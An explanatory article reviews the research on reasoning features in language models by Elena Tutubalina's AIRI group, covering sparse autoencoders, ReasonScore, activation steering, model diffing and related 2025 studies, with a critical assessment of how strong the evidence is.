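# Elena Tutubalina's work on reasoning features in language models and related interpretability research

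## Reasoning models, their reflective words and the search for directions inside them

Elena Tutubalina is a principal research scientist and research manager at AIRI, an artificial-intelligence institute in Moscow. In March 2025 she and six colleagues posted a study of *reasoning models*, which are language models trained to write a long chain of thought before answering. These models often use words like "wait", "maybe" and "alternatively" in their reasoning, and the team looked for patterns in a model's internal numbers that accompany those words. They reported internal directions for uncertainty, exploration and reflection, and found that amplifying some of these changed how long the model reasoned and how often it was right.

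The study appeared in conference proceedings a year later as Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*. Andrey Galichin is the first of seven authors, Tutubalina is the sixth, and Ivan Oseledets, AIRI's chief executive according to The Moscow Times (2026), is the last. The findings are the team's, and the paper does not identify Tutubalina's individual contribution. AIRI is a research partner of the bank Sber, according to the Russian AI Alliance's *Sberbank Summarized the Company's Research Activities in 2025*. A later paper by much of the same group, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, gives the affiliation as "AXXX". That does not seem to be a new name for the institute, since CNews' *AIRI представил экономичную текстовую модель для агентных задач* (2026) still called it AIRI on 30 November 2026.

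### Where the reflective words come from

The team worked on a small model derived from DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. DeepSeek-AI (2025) described R1's training in some detail in *DeepSeek-R1*, and those details affect what the reflective words might mean.

The developers first built a forerunner, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, by reinforcement learning alone: the model attempts problems, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring ones likelier. The score had two parts of equal weight, one for a correct final answer and one for putting the reasoning between the required markers. Nothing in it graded the reasoning itself. For each question the model wrote 16 responses, and response i with reward r_i received an "advantage" relative to the other fifteen:

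A_i = (r_i − mean of the 16 rewards) / (standard deviation of the 16 rewards)

Suppose 4 of the 16 responses are right and all 16 have the proper format. Each right response then gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The update makes the right responses more likely and the wrong ones less likely, with limits on how much the model can change at once. Over the whole run, accuracy on AIME 2024, a high-school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

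The responses grew longer during training and used more reflective words. Three experts chose ten such words, including "wait", "however", "verify" and "mistake", and their count rose five- to sevenfold. "Wait" was nearly absent at first, appeared occasionally between training steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000. DeepSeek-AI illustrated the change with what it called an "aha moment" in an intermediate version of R1-Zero. While solving an equation with nested square roots, the model squared both sides twice, reached a fourth-degree polynomial, and wrote: "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here." It then went back to the original equation and started again.

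The model may have learned to reflect because reflection helps, but the counts alone don't establish this. Longer responses have room for more of every word, and the spike in "wait" falls close to step 8,200, where the developers doubled the maximum response length to 65,536 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The advantage also applies to a response as a whole, so training reinforces every word in a successful response, whether or not that word contributed to the success.

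DeepSeek-R1 was trained in more stages than R1-Zero, because R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. The developers started over with a few thousand examples of "conversational, human-aligned" thinking, then applied reinforcement learning with an extra reward for sticking to one language. They followed this with more training on examples and a second round of reinforcement learning. R1's chatty manner is therefore partly a design choice. The *Nature* version of the paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), reports scores for the intermediate stages. The model scored 59.0% on AIME 2024 after the conversational examples and 74.0% after the first round of reinforcement learning, so it had its conversational manner before it gained a good part of its ability. But the examples contained worked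 solutions as well as a tone, so these scores don't show what the tone contributed.

The AIRI study used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (R1-Llama-8B from here on), which DeepSeek built from Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta with about eight billion parameters. DeepSeek trained it for two to three passes over some 800,000 examples. About 600,000 of them were reasoning traces that an intermediate version of R1 had written, and the developers kept only those with correct answers. The other 200,000 or so covered writing, factual questions and the like. DeepSeek did not use reinforcement learning on R1-Llama-8B itself, so the model learned to write "wait" by imitating the R1 traces.

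One training example shows what it had to imitate. The problem takes n terms of the form √((2k−1)² + a_k²), where the a_k are positive and add up to 17, and asks for which n the smallest possible sum is a whole number. The trace begins with a geometric picture in which each term is the length of one leg of a path from the origin to the point (17, n²). The words "Alternatively, I can think of calculus optimization techniques" introduce several lines of calculus, which arrive at √(n⁴ + 289). The next remark is "Wait, that seems too simplified. Let me check my steps." The check finds no mistake, and the trace reaches the right answer, n = 12.

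"Alternatively" marks a real change of method here, though an unnecessary one, since the straight line in the first picture already has length √(n⁴ + 289). "Wait" introduces a real check that changes nothing. These words serve less purpose in other traces from the same data. In one for a simple programming exercise, "wait" introduces a thought about capital letters that doesn't change the plan, and one for a comic poem about tentacles includes a "hmm".

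Reflective words such as "wait" may mark events inside the model, or they may only be a style. *Reasoning-related features discovered in large language models* (Khamadeev and Galichin, 2025), AIRI's own account for general readers, explains that the team started from these words because they openly signal uncertainty and self-reflection. The team hypothesized that the words coincide with moments of reasoning inside the model. This could be true even though R1-Llama-8B learned by imitating R1, because an internal estimate of whether the last step looks wrong may help it predict where R1 would write "wait". But a simpler rule might do nearly as well, for instance that "wait" tends to come at the start of a paragraph, just after a result. The text would look much the same either way, so the team examined the model's internal activations.

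### Activations and directions

A language model processes text through a stack of layers. For every token it holds a list of numbers, called the *activation*, which each layer revises in turn. In R1-Llama-8B the list has 4,096 entries. The AIRI team took activations from layer 19, about 60% of the way through the stack.

The obvious way to read such a list is one entry at a time, in the hope that entry 212 stands for doubt and entry 213 for geometry. This mostly fails. Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*, mention a single unit that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The usual explanation is that a model needs to represent far more concepts than it has entries, and does so by giving each concept a *direction*: a fixed pattern across all the entries at once. An activation is then a sum of a few of these patterns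 in different strengths. Korznikov and colleagues write the hypothesis as

x = a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + … + a_m f_m

where x is the activation, the f's are the directions, and the a's are strengths that are never negative and mostly zero. The number of directions, m, is much larger than the number of entries in x. The directions cannot all be at right angles to each other, so they interfere a little, but the interference stays tolerable so long as only a few are active at once. This is a hypothesis about how models work, and the rest of the method leans on it.

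### How a sparse autoencoder finds directions

If activations are sums of this kind, the task is to recover the directions from the activations alone. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a small separate network that attempts this. It has two parts:

- The encoder turns the activation x into a code, a much longer list of strengths: f(x) = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc). Each row of the matrix W_enc gives one score, b_enc adds a learned offset to it, and ReLU replaces every negative result with zero.
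- The decoder rebuilds the activation from the code: x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec. Each column of W_dec is one direction in the SAE's dictionary, and the code gives the amount of each to add.

A *feature* is a dictionary entry, with its direction and its strength on each token. The AIRI team's SAE had 65,536 features, sixteen for each number in the activation.

In a toy example, the activation has three entries, x = (3, 4, 2), and the dictionary has six directions, each of length 1. For simplicity, the encoder scores each direction by its inner product with x (the sum of the products of matching entries), although a real SAE learns its encoder and decoder separately. All offsets are zero except one.

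| Direction | Inner product with x | Offset | Strength after ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| d₁ = (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| d₂ = (−0.8, 0.6, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| d₃ = (0, 0, 1) | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| d₄ = (0, −0.6, 0.8) | −0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| d₅ = (0.6, 0, −0.8) | 0.2 | −0.5 | 0 |
| d₆ = (−1, 0, 0) | −3 | 0 | 0 |

The code is (5, 0, 2, 0, 0, 0), and the decoder computes 5 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) + 2 × (0, 0, 1) = (3, 4, 2), which is the original activation. All three entries of x are nonzero, but reconstructing it takes only two of the six directions.

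The SAE starts with more or less random numbers in these matrices and adjusts them over a great many activations to reduce a loss. Galichin and colleagues used

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ f_i ‖d_i‖

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which grows linearly with each strength in the code and is scaled by λ. The penalty multiplies each strength by the length of its direction because training the SAE could otherwise lower the penalty by making the strengths tiny and the directions long.

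With λ = 0.1, the code in the table has no reconstruction error and a penalty of 0.7. Dropping d₃ would reduce the penalty by 0.2 but add an error of 2² = 4, so keeping d₃ gives a lower loss. However, strengths of 4.95 and 1.95 would give a total loss of 0.695, slightly lower than that of the exact answer. The penalty therefore makes SAEs underestimate how strongly their features are active, which Shu and colleagues describe as shrinkage bias.

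The loss does not refer to doubt, reflection or any other concept. The SAE returns numbered directions, and people name each one after looking at the tokens on which it is strong. A low loss also does not guarantee that the dictionary contains the directions the model itself uses. Researchers have generally made the working assumption that it does, which Korznikov and colleagues, including Tutubalina, later tested.

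### Steering

Suppose a feature is strong whenever the model writes "wait" and goes back over a step. The feature might help to bring the rechecking about, or it might just register that the word has appeared. Watching the model run cannot settle which. *Steering* is a way to intervene: while the model writes, the researcher adds a multiple of the feature's direction to the activation at one layer and lets the later layers carry on from there. The AIRI team's version is

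x′ = x + γ f_max d

where d is the direction, f_max the largest strength the feature reached on a sample of text, and γ a number the researcher picks. A negative γ pushes the other way. In the toy case, with d = d₁, f_max = 5 and γ = 2, the activation goes from (3, 4, 2) to (9, 12, 2). The same formula works for directions from other sources, such as averages over the places where a behaviour occurs.

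Steering adds a vector but leaves the prompt and the model's weights unchanged. If steered responses differ from unsteered ones by more than the usual variation between runs, the vector caused the difference. In this sense, steering gives causal evidence about behaviour.

In October 2025, Tutubalina and the study's second author, Alexey Dontsov, introduced SAEs and steering to newcomers at *Understanding How LLMs Work*, an HSE University workshop in Moscow. Their slides, *Intro to Mechanistic Interpretability*, give the example of a feature for honesty, which makes the model act more honestly "to some extent" when strengthened. Tutubalina and Dontsov also warn that steering can break a model's alignment, and cite *The Rogue Scalpel*, a paper from their own group on how steering compromises safety.

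A direction that only made the word "wait" more likely would probably lengthen the reasoning too, because in the model's training data "wait" was usually followed by a second look. It might even raise accuracy, if second looks help. Steering could therefore cause longer and better answers even if the direction does not represent doubt or reflection. Distinguishing a direction that represents reflection from one that only promotes the word requires further comparisons, for instance with a push of equal size in a random direction, or with inserting "wait" into the text.

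## The March 2025 study and its evidence for reasoning features

In the AIRI study, Galichin and colleagues picked ten words that R1 uses more often than reference solutions do, searched the SAE for features that are active around those words, and checked the best candidates by hand. They then steered the model with some of the features that passed, and tested whether the same features existed in the model before its reasoning training. The last two steps matter most, because the search would find candidate features in any model that writes these words.

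### The ten words

To find the words, the team compared R1's reasoning traces in OpenThoughts-114k, a public dataset, with formal reference solutions to the same problems. For each word, they subtracted its frequency in the reference solutions from its frequency in the traces. They kept the words with the largest differences, dropped those that are very common in Google Books, and chose ten of the rest by hand. The choice drew partly on education research about "exploratory talk", in which pupils think aloud and probe each other's ideas.

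*Qwen3.5-4B TopK SAE · Layer 18*, a developer's documentation on Hugging Face for an SAE on another model, lists the ten as "alternatively", "hmm", "maybe", "wait", "perhaps", "let me", "therefore", "however", "but" and "another". The developer credits the method to the wrong authors, so this isn't the most careful source, but the list contains all six examples that Galichin and colleagues give. It differs from the list that DeepSeek's experts counted.

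R1's traces differ from reference solutions in tone as well as in thinking, so either difference could put a word like "hmm" on the list. Galichin and colleagues report that ablation experiments confirmed that the ten words have a functional role, but the conference paper gives no figures for this.

### The autoencoder and ReasonScore

The team trained the SAE on one billion tokens of text, half from real conversations with chatbots and half from OpenThoughts. On an average token, about 85 of the SAE's 65,536 features are active, and the features together account for 84.2% of the variance in the layer-19 activations. The study would miss any part of the model's reasoning that lies in the other 15.8%.

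*ReasonScore* is the team's measure of how far a feature's activity concentrates around the ten words. It divides the tokens into two groups. One group contains every token in a small window around a listed word, from two tokens before it to three tokens after, and the other contains everything else. The team used a window because a feature involved in doubt should be active while the doubt arises and while the model acts on it, as well as on the word itself. The score is

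ReasonScore = s_near × H^0.7 − s_far

Here s_near is the feature's share of all the SAE's activity near the words: its average strength there, divided by the sum of the average strengths of all 65,536 features. The term s_far is the same share for the remaining tokens. H is an entropy, which measures how evenly the feature's activity spreads over the ten words:

H = −(1 / log 10) × Σ p_r log p_r

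where p_r is the feature's average strength around word r, divided by the sum of those averages for all ten words. H is 1 if the feature is equally active around every word and 0 if it is active around only one.

Suppose a feature makes up 2% of the SAE's activity near the words and 0.5% elsewhere. Its score depends on how many of the words it covers:

| Words the feature is equally active around | H | H^0.7 | ReasonScore |
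|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | 1 | 1 | 0.015 |
| Five | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.011 |
| Two | 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.004 |
| "Wait" alone | 0 | 0 | −0.005 |

The entropy factor therefore removes features that only detect "wait", but not those that detect the whole family of words or respond to hesitant, chatty sentence openings. Such features spread their activity over the list much as a feature for doubt would. Ma, Liang and colleagues later tested this SAE for that kind of confusion in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026), on features they had selected by a different measure.

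The team calculated the scores on 10 million tokens from OpenThoughts and kept the top 0.3%, or about 200 features. A relative cut-off like this returns about 200 features whether or not any of them relates to reasoning. Galichin and colleagues call the exponent of 0.7 "a reasonable default" and say that both the exponent and the window size need further study.

### From 200 candidates to 46

For each of the 200 features, the team looked at passages where it was active and at the tokens whose probability it changed. A feature passed if the relevant concept was reliably present when it was active, it appeared across various reasoning tasks, and it affected the probabilities of tokens corresponding to reasoning. The team saw three kinds of behaviour among the 46 features that passed: uncertainty (feature #61104, for example), exploration (#25953) and reflection (#4395 and #46691). The activity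 of the other 154 was too ambiguous to classify with confidence, and the authors accept that some of them may also contribute to reasoning.

The last criterion makes the 46 features harder to interpret. A feature could satisfy it mainly by making "wait" or "maybe" more likely, so the selection favours features that promote reflective words as well as features that are active near them. The paper doesn't report how many people judged each feature, how often they agreed, or whether they looked at any low-scoring features for comparison.

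In a second, automatic check, the team steered with each feature at strengths from −4 to 4 and had OpenAI's GPT-4o describe how the responses changed. In the first version of the study, Galichin and colleagues illustrated this with feature #15136 and a puzzle about collecting coins on a grid. At −4, the response was two sentences that applied dynamic programming, a standard method for such puzzles. At +4, the model clearly deliberated more but kept the same method. It started on dynamic programming, considered a graph algorithm and rejected it.

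In the published version, GPT-4o's descriptions fell into groups such as "Self-Correction, Backtracking" and "Exploration of Multiple Methods", with only five of the 46 features in a mixed group called "Other Behavior". Some of the groups, such as "Structural and Logical Organization", have no obvious connection with uncertainty, exploration or reflection, so GPT-4o's descriptions support the manual labels only loosely.

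### What steering did to length and accuracy

The study's title comes from a steered response. When asked to convert the point (0, 3) to polar coordinates, R1-Llama-8B reasoned for about 1,500 tokens without steering and answered (3, π/2). With steering, it took about 2,000 tokens, wrote "I think I've covered all the bases here", and gave the same answer.

To set the steering strength γ, the team tested values from 1 to 8 with ten features on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. Values from 1 to 3 worked best, and the team chose 2. This is a strong intervention because it applies twice the feature's largest observed strength, even at tokens where the feature would normally be inactive.

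The team then steered the model with each of the 46 features on MATH-500. Nine raised accuracy by at least half a point, 29 had little effect or lowered it by up to two points, and eight lowered it by two to four points. Amplifying a typical "reasoning feature" therefore did not improve the model's math performance. Half a point is only two or three problems out of 500, so some of the 46 features would probably gain that much by chance.

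Galichin and colleagues took the nine best features, plus #3942, which made responses shorter, and tested all ten on AIME 2024, MATH-500 and GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. They sampled four responses to each question and scored the most common answer. Without steering, the model scored 53.3% on AIME 2024 with reasoning that averaged about 12,400 tokens, 93.2% on MATH-500 with about 3,900, and 50.0% on GPQA Diamond with about 7,900. The paper gives results for seven of the ten features. The table shows how each changed accuracy in percentage points, with the change in reasoning length in brackets.

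| Feature | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| #3942 | +3.4 (−10%) | −0.2 (−13%) | −3.5 (−15%) |
| #4395 | +3.4 (+19%) | +2.2 (+5%) | +2.0 (+8%) |
| #16441 | +6.7 (+13%) | +1.8 (+5%) | +4.0 (+5%) |
| #16778 | +3.4 (+14%) | +0.8 (+21%) | +1.0 (+14%) |
| #25953 | +6.7 (+3%) | +1.0 (+8%) | +3.0 (+3%) |
| #46691 | +3.4 (+13%) | +1.0 (+8%) | +4.0 (+1%) |
| #61104 | +13.4 (−3%) | +1.8 (−8%) | +3.0 (−5%) |

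The abstract reports a 2.2% performance gain and 20.5% longer reasoning traces, but the two figures come from different features. Feature #4395 raised the MATH-500 score by 2.2 points with traces about 5% longer, while #16778 lengthened traces by 20.5% with a gain of 0.8 points. The largest gain, 13.4 points on AIME, came from #61104, whose traces were shorter than normal on all three benchmarks. This is odd for a feature that the team associates with uncertainty, and it means that longer reasoning can't explain every improvement.

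The authors also write that seven of the ten features consistently improved accuracy and depth of reasoning. In the table, only five features raised accuracy and lengthened the traces on all three benchmarks. The other two are #61104 and #3942, and #3942 lost 3.5 points on GPQA Diamond.

It is unclear how much of the accuracy gain is real. The 13.4-point gain on AIME is four problems out of 30. Even if steering fixed four wrong answers and broke no right ones, a two-sided sign test would give p = 0.125. The MATH-500 gain for feature #4395 is 11 problems out of 500, which would be strong evidence if steering broke no right answers. But if it fixed 20 and broke nine, p would be about 0.06, and the paper doesn't report these counts. The team also picked these features because they did well on MATH-500, then scored them on it again, so the gains there are probably inflated.

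AIME and GPQA Diamond are better tests because the team didn't use them to choose the features. Steering with each of the six features chosen for accuracy improved scores on both. This evidence is weaker than it appears, because every comparison uses the same unsteered scores. If those happened to be low, all the features would look good. Even feature #3942 beat the baseline on AIME.

The first version of the study gives some reason to worry about this. In it, Galichin and colleagues reported an unsteered score of 54.0% on GPQA Diamond, using single responses instead of a majority vote. The later version used majority voting, which usually raises scores or at least doesn't lower them, yet its baseline is 50.0%. The settings may have differed, but the four-point drop is as large as the best GPQA gain in the later table, so none of the seven features would have beaten a baseline of 54.0%.

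That first version tested four other features. Accuracy rose with all four on AIME and with three on MATH-500, but fell with three on GPQA Diamond. The traces grew longer in all twelve comparisons. Across both versions, the effect on length is much better supported than the effect on accuracy.

However, the conference paper compares steering only with no steering, so it doesn't show how much steering equally strongly in a random direction would change length or accuracy. The figures above all come from layer 19 of one model, although the team reports results for other layers and a second model family in an extended version.

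The developer behind the Hugging Face documentation tried ReasonScore on Qwen3.5-4B, a small model from Alibaba. Tripling the strength of the five top-scoring features at once lowered accuracy on 50 school-level maths questions by eight percentage points, or four questions. Because the difference is so small and the SAE and steering method differed from AIRI's, this is weak evidence against the AIRI result. The developer concluded that the features capture the rhetoric of reasoning and not the computation.

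### Did the features exist before the reasoning training?

*Model diffing* compares a model's features before and after a stage of training. The team used a version that trains one SAE in several rounds. They first trained it on activations from Llama-3.1-8B, the base model, processing general text. They then continued training it in two ways, either switching the text to R1's reasoning traces and then the model to R1-Llama-8B, or making the same switches in reverse order. Each further round used 30% as many tokens as the first.

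After each round, the team checked whether the SAE's dictionary contained a close match for each of the original reasoning features. A match needed a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, which is an angle of at most about 46 degrees. Two random directions in a 4,096-dimensional space are nearly always close to 90 degrees apart, so matches by chance are very unlikely.

| Training of the SAE | Share of the 46 found | Share of the 200 found |
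|---|---|---|
| Base model, general text | 0% | 6% |
| … then reasoning model, general text | 0% | 9% |
| … then base model, reasoning traces | 4% | 17% |
| … then base model, reasoning traces; then reasoning model, reasoning traces | 60% | 78% |
| … then reasoning model, general text; then reasoning model, reasoning traces | 51% | 73% |

Galichin and colleagues conclude that most of the features emerge only after reasoning training, and that neither the reasoning data nor the reasoning model is enough alone.

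The second row makes the zeros hard to interpret. According to the study, R1-Llama-8B has these features, since the team found them there, yet the SAE found none of the 46 when that model processed general text. General text presumably contains few passages where a writer says "wait" and rechecks a calculation, so a dictionary entry for them would have been of little use to the SAE. The same could be true of the base model in the first row, so its 0% is weak evidence about what that model can represent.

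The more informative comparison is between the base model and the reasoning model when both read R1's traces. The SAE found 4% of the 46 features in the base model and 51% to 60% in the reasoning model. More exposure to the traces can't explain the whole gap, because the SAE in the last row also had only one round of training on them. So the change of model makes a difference.

It is less clear that reasoning training created the features. The training may instead have rotated directions that already existed, and a direction that moved by 50 degrees would count as absent. The authors acknowledge this, and other researchers found evidence later in 2025 that the base model already has a related direction. The original features also came from an SAE trained on the reasoning model, which gives the later rounds an advantage in any matching test. The same figures for ordinary features, such as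 those for geometry or punctuation, would help show how large that advantage is. If these also matched much better after the switch to R1-Llama-8B, the jump would have little to do with reasoning. The paper gives figures only for the 46 features and the 200 candidates they came from.

Even the best sequence recovered only 60% of the 46. The authors think this is because they continued training an existing SAE instead of starting from scratch each time. They say the 0.7 threshold, which they took from earlier work, is an empirical choice. They also say the method can produce false negatives and false positives, but they believe their main finding still holds.

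### How the claims changed

In the March 2025 abstract, Galichin and colleagues wrote of features that "drive reasoning" and called the work "the first mechanistic account of reasoning in LLMs". AIRI's summary, which Khamadeev and Galichin published that August, described the steering experiments as proof that the features are genuinely linked to reasoning. It reported a 13–20% increase in length, which is the range for #16778 alone in the later table.

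Galichin and colleagues had made the abstract more modest by the March 2026 conference version, presenting the study as "the first step towards a mechanistic understanding". They were less cautious in stating there that the features "are present only in models with reasoning capabilities". In the body of the paper, they say this of most of the features, and in the limitations section they acknowledge that their method may have missed some in the base model.

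## Steering vectors and thinking tokens in the studies of June to October 2025

In the March study, Galichin and colleagues started from words and used an SAE to find directions. Other groups, several of them also working on R1-Llama-8B, started from labelled behaviours or from the words themselves. Their results help answer two questions the March study left open, which are whether the directions existed before the reasoning training and whether words like "wait" contribute to the answer.

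### Computing a direction from labelled behaviour

In *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) compared 100 reasoning chains from DeepSeek-R1 with 100 answers from GPT-4o. They settled on six behaviours: restating the task, deduction, recalling outside knowledge, testing an example, stating uncertainty, and *backtracking* (giving up the current approach and trying another). They then had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 500 tasks in ten categories, ran the models on them, and had GPT-4o label each stretch of the reasoning with one of the six behaviours.

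One example is a riddle about something that has cities but no houses, and rivers but no water (a map). GPT-4o labelled the sentence "Maybe it's a city without residential buildings, but that doesn't fit perfectly" as example testing, and the next sentence, which begins with "Wait, perhaps", as backtracking.

The *steering vector* for a behaviour is a difference of two averages:

u = (mean activation where the behaviour occurs) − (mean activation over all the text)

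To get the vector u for a behaviour such as backtracking, Venhoff and colleagues averaged the activations over passages labelled with that behaviour, including the token just before each passage, and subtracted the overall mean activation. They then rescaled u to the length of the overall mean. For example, suppose activations have three entries and average (4, 1, 2) in backtracking passages and (3, 1, 0) overall. The difference is (1, 0, 2), with length √5. The overall mean has length √10, so the final vector is √2 × (1, 0, 2), or about (1.4, 0, 2.8).

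Subtracting the overall mean removes what all the text has in common but leaves in the vector anything that sets backtracking passages apart on average, including the word "wait" and its usual place at the start of a sentence.

To choose a layer for steering, the team estimated how much adding the vector at each layer would change the model's next-token probabilities. They skipped the earliest layers, where the vectors closely resembled those of individual tokens, and picked layer 12 for R1-Llama-8B. They then steered on 50 new tasks. Adding the vectors for backtracking, uncertainty and example testing made these behaviours more common, and subtracting the vectors made them rarer, in R1-Llama-8B and two distilled Qwen models.

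The team measured behaviour, not accuracy, so the experiment doesn't show whether the extra backtracking helped. It also relied on GPT-4o's labels, which the team says included some false positives and false negatives. If GPT-4o tends to label any sentence containing "wait" as backtracking, a vector that only promotes the word would seem to increase backtracking.

This supervised method takes much less compute than training an SAE on a billion tokens, and it targets the behaviour of interest directly. But it can only identify behaviours that someone has labelled, and it returns a vector whether or not the model has a distinct direction for the behaviour. An SAE can find directions that researchers weren't looking for, or split one behaviour into several. In the AIRI study, though, the choice of ten words still depended on human judgement.

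These were all small models that had learned to imitate R1. The interpretability company Goodfire trained two SAEs on the full R1, which has 671 billion parameters, and found features for backtracking there too. *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model*, Goodfire's report, says that steering worked only after R1 had written its usual opening, such as "Okay, so the user has asked a question about…". With some features, steering too strongly made R1 return to its normal behaviour before it became incoherent. Goodfire guesses that R1 detects the disturbance in its activations and corrects for it.

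### Did reasoning training create the directions or reuse them?

In July 2025, *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (Ward, Lin and colleagues) directly challenged the idea that the base model lacks these directions. Ward, Lin and colleagues changed the method for computing backtracking vectors in two ways. They took activations from shortly before the backtracking began, and they took them from the base model while it processed traces that R1-Llama-8B had written. The best window was 8 to 13 tokens before the backtracking, usually around the start of the preceding sentence.

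When Ward and colleagues added the base model's vector to R1-Llama-8B at layer 10, the model wrote "wait" and "hmm" far more often. A vector from R1-Llama-8B's own activations had about as strong an effect. The two vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.74. Neither vector made the base model backtrack.

The team compared the backtracking vector with other ways of disturbing the activations, such as adding a vector for deduction, the overall mean or random noise. It had a much larger effect than any of them. However, noise also produced a noticeable amount of "wait", in text that otherwise stayed coherent. In steering studies without such a control, including AIRI's, some of the extra reflection may therefore be a general reaction to any disturbance of the activations. The same would follow from Goodfire's guess about R1.

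Ward and colleagues also checked whether their vector simply promotes words like "wait". They multiplied it by the model's output matrix, which normally converts the final activation into a score for every token. The base model's layer-10 vector did not significantly boost "wait" or "but". Vectors from later layers did, but they steered the model less well. The layer-10 vector therefore does not directly encode these words, though it must make words like "wait" more likely through the later layers, since the team measured its effect by counting "wait" and "hmm".

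It isn't clear what the direction represents. It is present to some degree across much of the text and doesn't reliably coincide with backtracking. Ward and colleagues suspect it is one of several signals that together trigger backtracking. They call their result an existence proof from a single model.

The AIRI team had found almost none of its features in the base model. Part of the disagreement comes from what each method can detect. An SAE's sparsity penalty favours directions that are strong on a few tokens and absent elsewhere, so the SAE is unlikely to learn a direction present across much of the text. A difference of means easily detects such a direction. It also detects information that the base model represents but never uses, such as that an argument looks weak or that a paragraph is about to end.

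Both groups' results imply that the behaviour is new, since the base model did not backtrack even when Ward and colleagues steered it. The results conflict over the AIRI team's statement that the features exist only in models with reasoning capabilities. If this means that the base model has no related direction, Ward and colleagues' result counts strongly against it. Training may still have built new features around layer 19, close to the word itself, that respond to a signal already present at layer 10, but neither study tests this narrower claim.

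Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, found signs of both reuse and creation. They used a *crosscoder*, an SAE that describes the activations of two models with a single set of features. Each feature has one direction for each model. If the two directions are about equally long, the models share the feature. If one has almost no length, only the other model has the feature.

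They trained a crosscoder with 32,768 features on layer 15 of R1-Llama-8B and its base model. For each feature, they estimated how much the probability of "wait" would fall if they set the feature to zero just before the word. They kept the 50 features that promote "wait" most and the 50 that suppress it most. Both lists contained many features shared by the two models. None of the promoting features belonged only to the base model, and more of the suppressing features than the promoting ones belonged only to the reasoning model. The researchers advise taking this classification "with a grain of salt", because the method sometimes misclassifies features.

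### A base model with borrowed timing

In October 2025, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues claimed in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* that base models already have most of the reasoning mechanisms, and that reasoning training mainly teaches them when to use each one. To test this, they built a hybrid in which the base model generates the text and the reasoning model determines when to steer the base model.

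They first used a very small SAE to sort sentences from reasoning traces into about 15 categories. For each category, they trained a steering vector that makes the base model more likely to write the reasoning model's next sentence. They also trained a general "bias" vector for what whole traces have in common, such as the first-person style. At each token, the reasoning model's activations determine the category, and the matching vector steers the base model. The hybrid tries several steering strengths and keeps the token to which the reasoning model assigns the highest probability.

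The measure of success is the share of the accuracy gap that the hybrid closes:

gap recovery = (hybrid − base) / (reasoning model − base)

On MATH-500, the results were:

| Base model | Reasoning model | Base | Hybrid | Reasoning | Gap recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 66.2% | 68.4% | 78.6% | 18% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | R1-Llama-8B | 27.8% | 29.6% | 79.8% | 3.5% |
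| Qwen2.5-14B | R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 59.1% | 74.6% | 85.7% | 58% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 59.4% | 74.6% | 86.0% | 57% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | QwQ-32B | 63.4% | 84.4% | 86.4% | 91% |

The 91% is impressive, particularly as the hybrid steered only 12% of tokens. But in the team's ablations on that pair, the bias vector alone reached 76.8%, closing 58% of the gap. Choosing the category at random gave 77.8%, and replacing the category vectors with random ones gave 77.2%. A general push towards the style of a reasoning trace therefore added 13 points, and using specific vectors at the right moments added about seven more. The reasoning model also picks among the candidate tokens, so it supplies more than timing.

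For R1-Llama-8B, the hybrid barely helped on MATH-500, though it closed 56% of the gap on easier grade-school problems. Venhoff and colleagues note that the gains were lower for the smaller models and suggest that the steering directions in these models may be less clean. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) summed up the field's view as being that base models have these abilities and reinforcement learning teaches them when to activate them. Given the hybrid's results, that summary looks reasonable for QwQ-32B but less certain for R1-Llama-8B, which may instead have learned much that was new by copying R1's traces.

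### Do the thinking tokens matter for the answer?

Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Reasoning Dynamics with Mutual Information*, argued that words like "wait" and "hmm" come at the moments when a model's activations hold the most information about the correct answer. Measuring that information exactly is impractical with thousands of dimensions, so they used a substitute, the Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion:

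HSIC = trace(K_X H K_Y H) / (n − 1)²

K_X lists how similar each pair of activations is, K_Y does the same for the activations of the correct answers, and H centres both. The score is high when examples with similar activations also have similar answers.

The team calculated this at each step, using the last layer and 100 problems from the MATH dataset. They counted a step as a peak if its score exceeded the upper quartile by more than 1.5 times the interquartile range. If the middle half of the scores in a trace ran from 0.08 to 0.14, for example, a peak would have to exceed 0.23. In R1-Llama-8B, 4.8% of steps were peaks, or about 25 out of 511. The other five models had fewer, and the lowest share was 0.5%. Base models had lower scores on average and weaker peaks.

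Qian and colleagues decoded the activations at the peaks into words, which included "hmm" and "wait" but also "so", "let", "the" and "okay". For QwQ-32B, the frequent ones included "to" and "we". Many of these words merely open a sentence and don't signal reflection. The average number of steps was between 490 and 512 for every model, which suggests a cap of 512 tokens. R1-Llama-8B's reasoning on such problems often runs to thousands of tokens, so the peaks come mostly from its early stages.

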